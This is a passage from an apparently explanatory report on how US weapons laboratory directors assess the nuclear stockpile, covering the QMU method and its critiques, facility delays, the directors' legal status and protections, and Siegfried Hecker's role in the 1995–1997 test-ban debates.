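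GAO's main technical complaint was that the laboratories applied the method differently. Livermore started from "failure modes", specific ways a weapon could go wrong, and Los Alamos from "performance gates", the conditions a weapon must meet at each stage of the explosion. Livermore calculated a single ratio for a key failure mode of the W80, but admitted that it had limited scientific support for how it combined the uncertainties. Los Alamos preferred not to give such a ratio for the W76, partly because the Defense Department might think the method more formal than it was. Sandia's officials said the other two laboratories had left them out of the method's development. The 2003 white paper required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly", without saying how large the ratio had to be.

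GAO also criticized how NNSA managed the work. One plan had QMU finished in 2010, while another called for reducing the key uncertainties by 2014. NNSA told Congress that QMU was 10 percent complete at the end of fiscal year 2004 but could not document how it had measured this. An official said that the White House budget office wanted some targets as percentages, and that the actual figures were not very meaningful. One of GAO's five recommendations was that all three laboratories agree on a technical description of QMU and write it down.

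NNSA replied that QMU was already working and was the basis for the directors' recommendations in the annual assessment. It defended the differences between the laboratories by arguing that scientists trust a result more when different methods lead to it. That is a good reason to use different codes and different ways of estimating uncertainty, but not to use one symbol for two quantities, which makes it harder to tell whether the laboratories agree. The National Research Council's committee later made the same distinction, welcoming differences in method but calling the inconsistent definitions "unnecessary and confusing".

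The committee broadly endorsed QMU as "a sound and valuable framework", but warned that it "cannot be reduced to a black box of mathematical formulas". It also found that the laboratories had made limited use of the method. According to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, the 2007 assessment applied QMU explicitly to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one the laboratories assumed mattered most, and they had not yet applied it to safety or security. A Sandia representative described the laboratory as "one percent QMU-ized".

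This narrow coverage matters because a ratio gives no information about a failure that nobody has listed. The committee pointed out that a design change meant to increase the yield margin could make a weapon less safe if its high explosive accidentally detonated at a single point. An assessor who looked only at yield would count that change as an improvement.

QMU had nevertheless proved useful. Los Alamos applied it to the primary of the W88, whose designers had accepted a small margin to get a high yield for the weight. The work led to two design changes that the laboratory expected to increase the margin, and allowed it to close a significant finding investigation that had been open for nine years. The committee thought the ratio was most effective for tracking a weapon over time. For example, if the ratio falls as the gas in a weapon's gas bottle ages, designers can use it to decide when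 to replace the bottle. The definition of U matters less for this purpose, as long as it stays the same from year to year.

The laboratories went on using and refining the method. *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007) sets out Sandia's own framework for applying QMU to its work. Livermore's *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* describes QMU as a principal way to measure weapon performance, and mainly as a physics assessment of the risk that a weapon will not achieve its designed nuclear performance. QMU seems to have become routine, but as described, it still requires someone to choose the thresholds and ranges.

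### The facilities that supply the evidence

The laboratories can reduce some of the uncertainty by doing more experiments, but how many they can do depends on a small number of unusual machines. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), published in July, gives a mixed picture of the machines' condition. In 2024, NNSA drew up an internal plan listing 46 investments in scientific facilities over 20 years, and rated 33 of them as highly important to its missions.

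Three existing facilities need constant upkeep. Livermore's National Ignition Facility is nearly 20 years old, and Sandia's Z machine, which uses pulses of electric power to create extreme conditions, is nearly 30. Both need refurbishment to reduce the risk of catastrophic failure. NNSA had identified 26 maintenance tasks for the National Ignition Facility and 40 for Z, at a total cost of about $420 million through roughly 2031. The third facility is a research reactor that Sandia uses to test how parts withstand radiation. NNSA considers it close to the end of its life but does not expect to finish the replacement until fiscal year 2038.

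New equipment for subcritical experiments in Nevada is late. In 2023 NNSA expected one project, Advanced Sources and Detectors, to cost $1.8 billion and be ready in fiscal year 2030. By May 2025 it expected the project to cost over $2.2 billion and be ready in 2033. A smaller project has been delayed from 2026 to 2030, and its cost has risen to $233 million, almost twice the top of the original range.

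Delays like these mean directors will have to sign several more letters without data they had expected, while the weapons age and questions such as how long plutonium pits last remain in dispute. The delays do not make any warhead less reliable, but in the invented example they may keep U at 25 for years, because the experiment that could show which model is right has not taken place.

GAO also found that NNSA had not properly analyzed how many scientists, engineers and technicians it would need. The contractors estimated that the extra staff would cost $1.2 billion a year, but NNSA thought the data unreliable and dropped the question to meet a deadline for another plan. This gap may be as serious as the delays to the machines. Weapons designers had told the National Research Council's committee that their judgment rests on experience, and that fewer people would have it unless the laboratories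 kept attracting good staff and giving them projects. NNSA has promised a process for updating the facilities plan by the end of 2026 and an analysis of the workforce by December 2027.

### What the director adds

The technical report on each weapon type brings together the inspections, simulations and ratios. Senior weapons officials at the two responsible laboratories sign it. Each laboratory's director follows the work throughout, must approve the final assessment and then writes the yearly letter.

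Anyone who accepts the watch list, the models and the ranges should get the same ratios, and can see whether a margin has shrunk since last year and which uncertainty contributes most to the doubt. NNSA described QMU as a move from the individual judgment of designers, whose authority came from the test program, toward results that other people can repeat. This helps a director, who cannot personally check the work of more than 1,000 people but can ask which assumption a result depends on.

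The director has to decide whether a ratio of 1.2 is good enough, because the calculations do not show that, and whether to believe the model that gives 1.2 or the one that gives 2. A cautious director might report the lower figure and ask for an experiment to decide between the models. Another might point out that the first model has predicted earlier experiments better and report no loss of confidence. Both could defend their choice, but the President would get different advice from each. The director must also judge whether anything is missing from the watch list, which no ratio can measure.

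The laboratories assess each failure mode separately because, as NNSA told GAO, spare margin in one place generally cannot make up for a shortage in another. No formula combines the results into a verdict on the weapon. A director who expresses confidence in the whole stockpile, as McGill did in 2025, has weighed many such results and formed an opinion.

The source of a doubt also matters when the director must say whether a nuclear test is necessary. If 10 percent of the weapons in a stockpile have a manufacturing fault, one test would reveal little, because the device tested would probably be a good one. A test could reveal a great deal if the doubt is about physics common to every weapon of the type, provided the device is typical. A director who distrusts the model of the primary therefore has a stronger case for a test than one who distrusts the workmanship, even if both put the chance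 of failure at 10 percent.

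## Whether the assessment is advice or an exercise of government power

A laboratory director works for a private company, yet the country's nuclear deterrent may depend on the director's decision that a ratio of 1.2 is good enough. Governments routinely buy advice from companies, so the arrangement is ordinary if that decision is advice. If it is an exercise of government power, US law may require a federal employee, or someone appointed as the Constitution prescribes, to make it.

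The question is hard partly because authority can be formal or practical. A person has formal authority over a decision if the law treats their choice as the government's. A person has practical authority if the official with formal authority will nearly always follow their view, often for lack of any other basis for deciding. Similarly, a patient has the legal right to decide whether to have an operation, but most patients do what the surgeon recommends.

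No court appears to have ruled on the laboratory directors' legal status, and no legal scholar appears to have applied the relevant tests to them. Any conclusion about them is therefore an inference from statutes, government opinions and cases about other people.

### The argument for a sovereign judgment

The argument that the directors exercise a sovereign judgment, meaning one made on the state's behalf in a matter reserved to government, starts with the fact that Congress itself assigned them the assessment. An agency normally decides what work it wants from a contractor and writes this into the contract, but NNSA could not take this job away from the directors by changing a contract. The text of section 6117 on PolicyRisk lists them under the heading "Covered Officials", next to a military commander. GAO noted in 2007 that each director prepares the report individually, so the judgment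 also belongs to a particular person.

But Congress can name someone as an adviser, and elsewhere it has described the directors that way. The U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability* (10 U.S.C. 6126) declares that the "advice of the persons required to provide the President and Congress with assurances" about the weapons should be scientific and free of politics. "Assurances" is a stronger word than "advice", and the declaration only expresses Congress's opinion, so it does not settle the matter, but it does suggest that Congress saw no conflict between requiring the directors' views by law and treating them as advice.

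Another premise concerns the word "determination". Congress asked the directors for an "assessment" of the weapons' condition but a "determination" of whether a nuclear test is necessary. Lawyers often use "determination" for a decision that settles something, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit. But a director's determination has only one legal effect, which is to require a fuller report if the director finds a test necessary. The statutory section also assumes that any order to test would come from the President.

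The secretaries must pass on each report "without change," whereas officials can usually rewrite a contractor's draft before it becomes the agency's position. This protects the report from editing but still seems to leave it as advice, because the secretaries can reject it in the conclusions they send with it, much as a judge can decide not to believe an expert witness's testimony but cannot edit it.

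That reply is weaker against the next premise, that few officials can check what a director tells them. NNSA's federal staff is far smaller than the laboratories', secrecy rules out most outside experts, and even Strategic Command's advisers were mostly retired insiders when GAO studied them. A secretary has the right to reach a different conclusion, but that right is of little use without grounds for one. A secretary can still question the three directors, compare what they write, and read the summaries of the red teams' findings. These are reasonable ways to find a weak argument, but they would not reveal an error that all the laboratories had made.

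Finally, the directors' answers are still advice even though they bear on nuclear testing and deterrence, which are among the most central concerns of government. A finding that a test was necessary would put pressure on the president to end a moratorium that has been kept since 1992, and a loss of confidence in a warhead could change the country's war plans. Similarly, an intelligence analyst's estimate may lead to a war, but the analyst is only advising the people who decide.

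A director's signature has no legal effect, so the argument fails as a claim about formal authority. It is fairly strong as a claim about practical authority, almost entirely because too few officials could check the work. How much this matters legally depends on which test applies.

### Work that only federal employees may do

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) adopted this definition for the civilian agencies, which include the Department of Energy. The definition covers "value judgments in making decisions for the Federal Government" and acts that "bind the United States to take or not to take some action",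 but it does not normally cover "providing advice, opinions, recommendations, or ideas to Federal Government officials".

The annual assessment is advice under that wording, because it goes to officials and binds nobody. But the word "normally" leaves some room for doubt, and the office gave agencies two tests for doubtful cases.

Under one test, a function is inherently governmental if by its nature it involves "the exercise of sovereign powers." The office's examples are representing the United States in an intergovernmental body, arresting a person and sentencing someone to prison. A director's report resembles none of these. Ordering a nuclear test might, but the directors cannot order one.

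Under the other test, a contractor may not exercise discretion that "commits the government to a course of action" unless existing policy already sets a range of acceptable decisions and officials oversee the result, with final approval where necessary. A contractor may develop options, choose research methods and emphasize certain conclusions, as long as an official can override those choices. The assessment seems to pass, because the President and the secretaries can act against a director's view.

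Congress has not set a pass mark, so a director's view of how much confidence is enough is partly a value judgment. The armed forces limit that judgment by setting the requirements a warhead must meet, but they cannot specify how much doubt about a computer model is tolerable for every possible problem. In the earlier example, one scientist might establish that the margin is only slightly larger than the uncertainty, while someone else decides whether the country should accept that. The director currently does much of both. The secretaries can also decide whether to accept it, but they need to notice that there is a choice to make.

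The office addressed this kind of problem when it wrote that an agency should not use a contractor whose work is "so close to a final agency product, as to effectively preempt" the officials' decision. Its remedy was for agencies to keep enough trained federal employees to evaluate the work independently and approve or reject it. So practical authority counts under this test. If the secretaries signed whatever the directors' reports implied because nobody in their departments could evaluate the reports, a critic could fairly argue that the contractors had taken over the decision, regardless of how the statute described their role.

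More than 30,000 people commented on the draft policy, most of them through a form letter that complained of excessive outsourcing. The letter asked the office to treat more kinds of work as inherently governmental, including the maintenance and repair of weapons systems. The office did not add maintenance and repair. It relied instead on a wider category, "critical functions", which an agency needs in order to control its own mission. Contractors may perform these functions if the agency keeps enough expertise to understand the work, develop alternatives and manage the result. The annual assessment fits this description well, although no official ruling appears to classify it. If it is a critical function, the legal question becomes whether NNSA has enough competent staff, which is much harder to answer than whether the directors may sign.

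The office also wanted Congress and the public to be able to tell contractors' work from the government's when contractors do work that comes close to exercising government power. The ban on changing the directors' reports helps by keeping each report plainly the director's own. If officials could rewrite a report, readers might mistake it for a government finding.

The procurement rules have changed since 2011. In the rewritten part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, published as *FAR Overhaul*, the central ban is one sentence: "Contracts must not be used to perform inherently governmental functions." The rewritten subpart doesn't define these functions, so the FAIR Act's definition still matters. The subpart lists functions that contractors may not perform, such as commanding military forces, determining foreign policy and approving federal licensing actions and inspections. A second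 list covers work that contractors may generally do but that can become inherently governmental, including policy analysis and inspection services. So a contractor can inspect something, but an official has to approve the inspection. Assessing weapons is on neither list, but it is closer to inspecting than to approving.

Before an agency contracts for services, an official must now determine in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. The official should focus on how far the circumstances "restrict the discretionary authority, decision-making responsibility, or accountability" of the people who will use the work. The new text is shorter than the old but keeps the concern about practical authority. Under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7*, that department's contracting officers have used the new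 text since February 1, 2026, but the deviation does not cover the Energy Department, which is responsible for the laboratories' contracts. In June 2026 the FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies that writes the regulation, included this part in a proposed rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), the June proposals would replace the interim texts with permanent ones. The new wording does not seem to change the directors' position.

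Companies run the laboratories under management and operating contracts, which are subject to a separate limit. The codified *Subpart 17.6* bars agencies from using these contracts for "determining basic Government policies" or for exercising regulatory powers in the government's name. A director who reports that a warhead has lost margin does neither, but one who announced that the United States would resume testing would be trying to determine basic policy.

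Even if the assessment failed the test, it isn't clear that anyone could stop it. The policy letter creates no rights enforceable in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement* (2014) adds that a court could find a function inherently governmental on constitutional grounds without necessarily preventing the executive branch from contracting it out. Section 6117 assigns the duty to the head of the laboratory, whoever employs them. The government could satisfy both laws by making the directors federal employees, but that would remove some of the separation that makes their opinions valuable.

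### Officers of the United States

A finding that the directors were "Officers of the United States" would cause more trouble, because a company could not simply hire them. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the President to appoint such officers with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let the President alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser ones.

*Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, defines an office as a "continuing" position that carries "a portion of the sovereign powers of the federal government", which it describes as the power "to bind third parties, or the government itself, for the public benefit". The Supreme Court applied a similar test in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), a case about the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house judges. According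 to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), an officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States".

The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) combined these formulas. The Office explained that the 2007 wording had not been meant to cover everyone who exercises a small amount of government power, and stressed that the position must be part of the federal government "for constitutional purposes".

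A laboratory director probably holds a continuing position. In the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court decided that surgeons who occasionally examined people for the government were not officers, nor was a merchant chosen to appraise goods in a single customs dispute. A director, by contrast, has a statutory duty that recurs every year and passes to each successor. Whether the law established the position is less clear, because section 6117 refers to the head of a laboratory without creating that position.

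The case for officer status looks weakest on the requirement of significant authority. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people who were not officers could investigate and gather information for the Federal Election Commission, since Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees. Only officers could make rules, bring enforcement suits or determine who was eligible for public funds. A congressional committee could also investigate the state of the stockpile, if it had the expertise. A director does make a "determination", but it does not change anyone's legal rights, whereas the commission's determination could make a candidate ineligible for funds.

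Some lawyers think advisory posts are clearly not offices. The legal scholar Tuan Samahon took this view of "purely advisory positions", as Point of Order's *More on White House Czars and the Appointments Clause* (2009) reported. The blog's author was less sure that *Buckley* limits officers to people with significant authority. In *Lucia*, Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch suggested a broader definition that covers every federal civil official with "responsibility for an ongoing statutory duty". The directors certainly have such a duty. The Office of Legal Counsel rejected the broader definition, partly because it could turn much of the federal workforce into officers.

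If the Court ever adopted it, the outcome would depend on whether the directors are federal officials. The label in section 6117 would not decide that. Congress once declared that the passenger railroad Amtrak was not a government agency, but in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) the Court treated it as part of the government because the government had created it by a special law and kept the permanent power to appoint most of its board. In a later Amtrak case, the Court looked to "the practical reality of federal control and supervision".

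Private organizations own or make up the companies that run the laboratories, and Honeywell existed long before it was involved with Sandia. These facts point away from federal status. But the government owns the sites, pays for the work and sets the objectives, and a consortium such as Triad exists to run a laboratory. The 2025 opinion cautioned that the *Lebron* test, which grew out of cases about government corporations, may not suit every situation. The directors are probably outside the federal government for this purpose, but a court that cared mostly about practical control could reasonably conclude the opposite.

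### Power in private hands

If the directors are private persons, the Appointments Clause does not apply to them, but Congress and the agencies still may not give private parties the power to govern. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because those producers could impose rules on competitors with conflicting interests.

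Congress responded with a law that let boards of coal companies only propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or modify. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the agency and under its "authority and surveillance".

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same distinction to a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. A private company projects the fund's costs every quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the projections to set what carriers must pay. The challengers argued that the commission rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it was enough that a private recommendation could not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless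 of how freely given".

Kagan also explained why a high approval rate proves little. The company might discuss its figures informally with the commission before submitting them, or its task might be so narrow that there was seldom anything to dispute. Both explanations could apply to the stockpile assessments. A lack of written disagreement could also mean either that the directors and the Secretary of Energy had already settled their differences at their briefing or that the Secretary did not know what to ask. Under Kagan's reasoning, a court would not need to determine which explanation was correct.

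The comparison with the telephone fund is imperfect, because the FCC controls the private company that helps it much more tightly than the secretaries control the directors. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections. The secretaries cannot revise a director's report, and section 6126 forbids anyone to constrain a director from presenting "professional views" to the President or Congress. Someone could argue that a director is hardly subordinate if no official may correct the director's report.

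The FCC probably needs the power to revise the projections because they end up in a bill that carriers have to pay. A director's report leads to no bill or rule for anyone else. The government lets the directors write freely and keeps every decision that might follow. This arrangement seems compatible with *Sunshine Anthracite*, although no court has considered it. A statute that let one AI company license its competitors' systems, with no official able to overrule it, would look much more like *Carter Coal*.

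The directors probably pass all three tests, largely because in each case an official decides whether to act on their opinion. Only the rules on inherently governmental functions also address whether that official is capable of disagreeing. Cases of actual disagreement show more clearly how much this matters.

### The President refuses a test

If the director of Los Alamos determines that a nuclear test is necessary to resolve a doubt about the W88, and the President refuses to order one, the director's report must still go to Congress. But section 6117 does not require the President to order the test, or even to give a reason for refusing.

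By law the President decides whether to conduct a nuclear test, and probably in practice too. The director cannot conduct one without the government's site, money and nuclear material. Congress could hold hearings or use the budget to put pressure on the President, and the director's report would give it a good reason to do so. A finding that a test is needed would have threatened a treaty under Safeguard F, but now it would be an argument for changing a national policy.

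The director and the President need not even contradict each other. The director has answered whether a test is necessary to resolve a technical issue. The President has to decide whether resolving it is worth a test, knowing that other countries might test in response. That is a political choice the director has no special expertise in, and a director who tried to settle it by slanting the technical answer would be doing the job badly.

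The refusal would still leave a doubtful warhead in service, at least until the government retired or refurbished it. The director would have to assess it again the next year, and could list the lack of a test among the matters that made an accurate assessment difficult. The President would then have to keep hearing about the missing test.

### A director will not certify a new warhead

A new warhead is a harder case. Section 6117 covers only weapon types already in the stockpile, so the director's task is to certify the design rather than assess it. Suppose the director declines to certify it because simulations of the primary disagree and no past test resembles the design closely enough.

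NNSA releases weapons to the military, so the government makes the formal decision to put the warhead into service. Section 6117 does not make a director's certificate a condition of that release. Department procedures may well require one, but officials who write a procedure can generally change or waive it.

In practice, the director could probably stop the warhead for a long time by withholding the certificate. A secretary can answer an unfavorable report with a favorable conclusion, but could not expect to reassure anyone by writing a missing certificate on the director's behalf. Few officials would want to release the warhead anyway and have to explain to the armed forces and Congress why its designers would not vouch for it, especially if it later turned out to have a fault.

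A director's refusal to certify a warhead comes closer to an exercise of power than anything in the yearly reports, because it can have an effect without any official agreeing to it. The government has ways around a refusal, such as paying for more experiments or asking the other design laboratory for a second opinion. The military can also relax a requirement, perhaps by accepting a lower yield, and the director might then be able to certify the warhead honestly. That would be a sensible division of labor, with the government choosing what the weapon has to do and the director judging whether it will do it. If the government instead pressed the director to certify that the warhead met the original requirement, the certificate would not be evidence that it did.

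The legal position would change if Congress required a director's signature before any new warhead could enter the stockpile and gave no official the power to overrule a refusal. A contractor's employee would then hold a formal veto that could bind "the government itself", in the words of the 2007 opinion, and the director's decision would be difficult to describe as advice. It is uncertain whether this would be unconstitutional. The veto would be milder than the power at issue in *Carter Coal*, because it would affect the government's own weapons and not a rival company's business.

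### The Secretary disagrees with all three directors

If all three directors express confidence in the stockpile but the Secretary of Energy disagrees, the Secretary can still tell the President that a warhead is unreliable. The Secretary of Defense may agree or reach a different conclusion, because the statute allows the two secretaries to report separately. The President can side with any of them.

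Formally, the directors can only persuade, even when they are unanimous, but in practice their unanimous judgment would be hard to overcome. If the Secretary claimed that the physics was wrong, the President would want to know who had done the calculations, and almost everyone qualified to do them works for the directors. The Secretary would need support from a red team, the Strategic Command advisers or an outside panel with access to the data.

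The Secretary would have a stronger case for rejecting the directors' view of how much risk is tolerable than for disputing their figures. If all three directors agree that a warhead's margin is 1.2 times its uncertainty and that this is adequate, the Secretary can accept the ratio and still want more room for error, without needing a competing simulation. Nobody elected the directors to decide how cautious the country should be, and their expertise gives them only a limited advantage on that question.

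A Secretary might also have a worse motive, such as wanting an excuse for a nuclear test or a new weapons program. The President and Congress would then have three signed reports contradicting the Secretary's account. The directors could not stop the President from ordering a test, but their reports would keep the Secretary from claiming that the laboratories had asked for one.

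## Independence from the government

The government pays for each weapons laboratory and decides which company runs it, so a director has reason to hesitate before reporting unwelcome news or contradicting the Secretary of Energy. Since 1997 Congress has tried to reduce the risk that directors will hold back, through the provision now at 10 U.S.C. 6126.

### What section 6126 protects

Under the current U.S. Code, no one may "take any action against, or otherwise constrain" a laboratory director from presenting professional views to the President, the National Security Council or Congress. The heads of the production plants and the members of the Nuclear Weapons Council have the same protection. All of them may speak about the safety, security, reliability or credibility of the stockpile and nuclear forces, and about the facilities and capabilities that support them. A director could tell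 a senator that a warhead had lost margin, or that a machine needed to study the problem was wearing out.

Section 6126 does not include the press or the public among its protected audiences. It would protect a director who criticized a test ban's effect on the stockpile in an open Senate hearing, but not one who made the same remarks in a newspaper.

Congress limited the protection for views about facilities and capabilities so that it does not affect the "interagency budget process", in which the White House budget office settles what each department will request. A director may tell Congress that a laser needs repairs, but probably could not use section 6126 to challenge a decision to leave the repairs out of the request. This limit does not apply to views about the weapons themselves. In practice, views about facilities and views about weapons overlap, since a director may be losing confidence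 in a warhead because the experiments meant to study it have lost their funding.

The 2012 edition of the U.S. Code and the later amendment notes in the U.S. Code show how the coverage has changed:

| Date of change | Who must not interfere | Whose views Congress protected | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | Representatives of the President | Directors of laboratories and plants, Council members, the commander of Strategic Command | Safety, security, effectiveness and reliability of the stockpile |
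| January 2013 | Any individual | The same people | Safety, security, reliability or credibility of the stockpile and nuclear forces; supporting capabilities and infrastructure |
| December 2019 | Any individual | Directors and Council members only | The same subjects |

The 2013 change extended the ban beyond the executive branch, so it now seems to cover executives of the company that employs the director. The commander probably lost no protection in 2019, because the commander sits on the Council and is still protected as a member. When Congress moved the provision to Title 10 in December 2025, it changed only headings and margins.

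Two smaller changes in the 2013 wording could matter in a dispute. The law originally protected a director's "individual views" and now protects "professional views", which may exclude opinions on policy. It also barred officials from acting against a director "for presenting" those views, which clearly covers punishment afterward. It now bars anyone from constraining a director "from presenting" them, which fits an attempt to silence the director in advance. The ban on "any action against" a director presumably still covers both, but an official could argue that dismissing a director after a hearing had not constrained the director from testifying at it.

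### Remedies

Section 6126 sets no penalty for anyone who breaks it. It gives the director no right to sue, no office to complain to and no promise of reinstatement, and courts rarely infer a right to sue that Congress did not write into the law. The director's practical remedy is to go to the congressional defense committees, which can summon the officials responsible and write the department's next authorization bill.

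There is no well-known case of a director invoking the section. Officials may respect it, or apply pressure in ways that nobody would call retaliation. A director might also have cited it privately and made an official back down without leaving a public trace.

Whistleblower laws give contractor employees remedies for retaliation. Under 41 U.S.C. 4712, a company working for a civilian agency may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing to recipients such as a member of Congress, an inspector general or GAO. Protected reports include those about gross mismanagement of a federal contract, a violation of law related to the contract, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee who is punished can complain to the agency's inspector general, and the agency can then order the company to reinstate and compensate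 the employee. If the agency refuses, the employee can go to federal court.

In 1999 Congress passed another law to protect whistleblowers in the Energy Department's defense programs, including contractors' employees. It covers those who take classified evidence of wrongdoing to the department's inspector general, the FBI or the congressional committees that oversee the department.

Both laws appear to cover laboratory directors, who are employees of the contractor even when they are also its president. But the laws are poorly suited to the annual assessment, because a director who thinks the W88's primary has too little margin is not accusing anyone of mismanagement or a crime. A safety fault might count as a danger to the public, but a doubt about yield probably would not. Section 6126 is more useful because it protects an opinion whether or not anyone has done wrong. The 1999 law might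 help if officials misrepresented a director's opinion, since it also covers evidence of a false statement to Congress about an important fact.

The laboratory's scientists do not have the director's protection, because section 6126 does not mention them. If the director left a designer's doubts out of the letter, the designer would have to rely on the whistleblower laws and describe the omission as wrongdoing. An honest technical disagreement would rarely qualify as that. The designer would do better to persuade a red team, because the director must summarize the red team's findings.

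### Influence without retaliation

NNSA can influence an assessment without threatening anyone. When GAO studied the process, NNSA officials routinely commented on draft technical reports. Such comments can catch mistakes and lead authors to produce better evidence. They can also wear down a scientist, who may soften a warning after defending it through several drafts.

According to GAO, officials had less influence over the director's own report because the director chose its form and they could not change it. A director can restore a warning that the technical staff toned down, but only if he or she knows an earlier draft was stronger. The government also has some influence over the contractor's fee and the director's job, which could make a director cautious before anyone at NNSA comments.

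Officials can also choose the question the laboratories are asked. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense and of energy, complained about this at an October 1997 hearing (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*, 1997). He said that nobody had asked the laboratories how to maximize confidence in the weapons, because the obvious answer was to test them periodically. Instead, he said, the government had asked how best to sustain confidence once testing had ended, and the laboratories had answered with the stewardship program.

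Schlesinger opposed the test ban treaty, but whatever one thinks of the treaty, he was right that a director can answer a narrow question honestly and still leave the listener with a misleading impression. Congress later reduced this problem by requiring directors to identify tests that might have value even if they are not necessary, which lets directors say what they would do if policy allowed it.

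### Hecker's conditional endorsement

In 1995 Congress had not yet enacted any of these protections. Siegfried Hecker had directed Los Alamos since 1986, and the Clinton administration wanted his support for a ban on all nuclear explosions. He described the negotiations to the historian Richard Rhodes in *Siegfried Hecker's Interview* (2001), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

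That spring, the three directors met Energy Department leaders and senior officers at Strategic Command's headquarters in Omaha to discuss what they could learn from tests of different sizes. Hecker recalled that tests of about a kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) would have met most of the existing stockpile's needs. Smaller tests would have been less useful. Los Alamos also valued "hydronuclear" experiments, which release less nuclear energy than four pounds of high explosive, but Livermore thought them less important. Most people at the meeting favored a limit of a few hundred tons.

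General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then asked the directors whether they absolutely had to test to keep the stockpile safe and reliable. Hecker answered that he could not say they did, but he also could not promise the weapons would stay that way without tests. Hecker believed that if the directors had called testing essential, Shalikashvili would have recommended it to the President. If Hecker was right, the three directors, all contractor employees, could have changed the military's advice on a major treaty, although Clinton might still have rejected that advice.

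Hecker also asked how a future director would manage to tell a president that he had lost confidence in a weapon. Hecker believed, though he wasn't certain, that Shalikashvili came up with the solution, which was for the government to ask the directors every year so that one with bad news would find it easier to deliver. If Hecker remembered correctly, the annual assessment was intended from the start partly to help directors speak candidly.

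In early August, Charles Curtis, a senior Energy Department official, and Victor Reis, who ran its weapons programs, called Hecker to say that the President had chosen a complete test ban. Curtis asked Hecker whether he would endorse a statement that the directors had assured Clinton the country could maintain its deterrent without testing. Hecker agreed, provided that the safeguards were part of the strategy. He also told them not to present him as a supporter of the treaty. He regarded the ban as a handicap that the President was entitled to impose, and promised that the laboratory would do its best to work with it.

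Hecker's condition was weaker than it sounds, because the administration had already drawn up the safeguards he was asking for. Officials described them during the same call, and Clinton was about to announce them. But the condition put on record what Hecker's support depended on, and he could refer to it later if the government neglected the stewardship program.

In the announcement, reproduced in the White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), Clinton said the directors had "assured" him that "we can meet the challenge". When senators later asked Reis whether the directors had given such an assurance, he replied that they had assured the President, through the National Security Council's staff, that stewardship "offered the best chance to maintain the nuclear stockpile" if political support continued. Even a program that offered the best chance could fail, and Clinton acknowledged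 this a few sentences later, so his full statement was reasonably fair. But quoting only his sentence about the directors would make them sound surer than they were. Hecker had accepted that sentence, though it was stronger than what he had told Shalikashvili.

### Letters to the Senate in 1997

Senator Jon Kyl, a determined opponent of the treaty, sent 21 questions to the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore in 1997. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs printed their September answers with the record of the October hearing. Neither director appeared in person. The invitation to Livermore's director, Bruce Tarter, arrived too late, so he sent a written statement.

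Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to Kyl that confidence in the stockpile had "decreased somewhat" since the last test, and called the decline inevitable but so far manageable. He sent a copy to Reis, the official who oversaw his work. A month later, Reis told the senators that he had as much confidence in the weapons as in 1993, or perhaps more. Anyone who read the record could see that Hecker was less optimistic than Reis.

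Tarter wrote that he still had confidence in the weapons. He reported no decline in that confidence, but said it would fall to an unacceptable level without either a successful stewardship program or extensive testing. The directors also disagreed about what kind of test would be useful. Tarter thought 500 tons was the smallest yield that would help check the tools for assessing a weapon's performance. Hecker suggested one or two tests a year, and wrote that 10 kilotons would be sufficient in most cases and one kiloton would be of substantial help. Both preferred a well-funded stewardship program to an occasional test without one.

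In a letter of September 9, 1997, to the secretaries of energy and defense, Hecker certified five types of weapon as safe and reliable without a resumption of testing "at this time". But he also reported aging materials and old manufacturing defects, and said he had given only an interim certification to a version of the B61 bomb modified to penetrate the ground. He expected even the final certification to be less certain than those that had followed nuclear tests. He warned of "rising confidence but diminishing competence" if the staff trusted the new computer tools too readily.

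This unclassified letter offers a rare chance to compare what a director told the secretaries with what he told a senator the same month. Hecker expressed much the same reservations to both. The comparison is limited because he had sent the technical details to Reis in classified reports.

Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, read out blunter remarks that senior laboratory and department officials had made to his staff, including "I am skeptical of the Stockpile Stewardship Program." Cochran said almost all the experts would have preferred to delay joining the treaty until the program was more mature. He did not name the speakers, so there is no way to know whether any director was among them. Robert Barker, an assistant to Tarter, testified under his own name that an immediate return to regular testing would be best for the stockpile's reliability and that he saw no benefits in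 ratifying the treaty. So at Livermore, at least, an employee could publicly oppose a president's central arms control policy.

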